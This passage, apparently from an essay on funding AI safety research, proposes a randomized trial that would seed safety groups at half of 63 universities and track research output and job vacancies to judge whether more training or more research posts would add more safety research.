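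To measure the effect on total safety research, funders would have to vary the amount of training or the number of research posts and then count the research that follows. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative could start its first new groups at a randomly chosen half of the 63 leading American universities that had no safety group in 2026, and after three years compare how many students from each half do safety research. Graduates of the new groups might still take jobs from people at other universities, so the initiative would also need employers to report how long each research post stays open and how many of the applicants they would have been happy to hire. If posts stay empty because nobody is good enough, more training could increase the amount of research. If each post attracts five people whom the employer would gladly hire, the money would be better spent on more posts and on senior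 researchers to supervise them.
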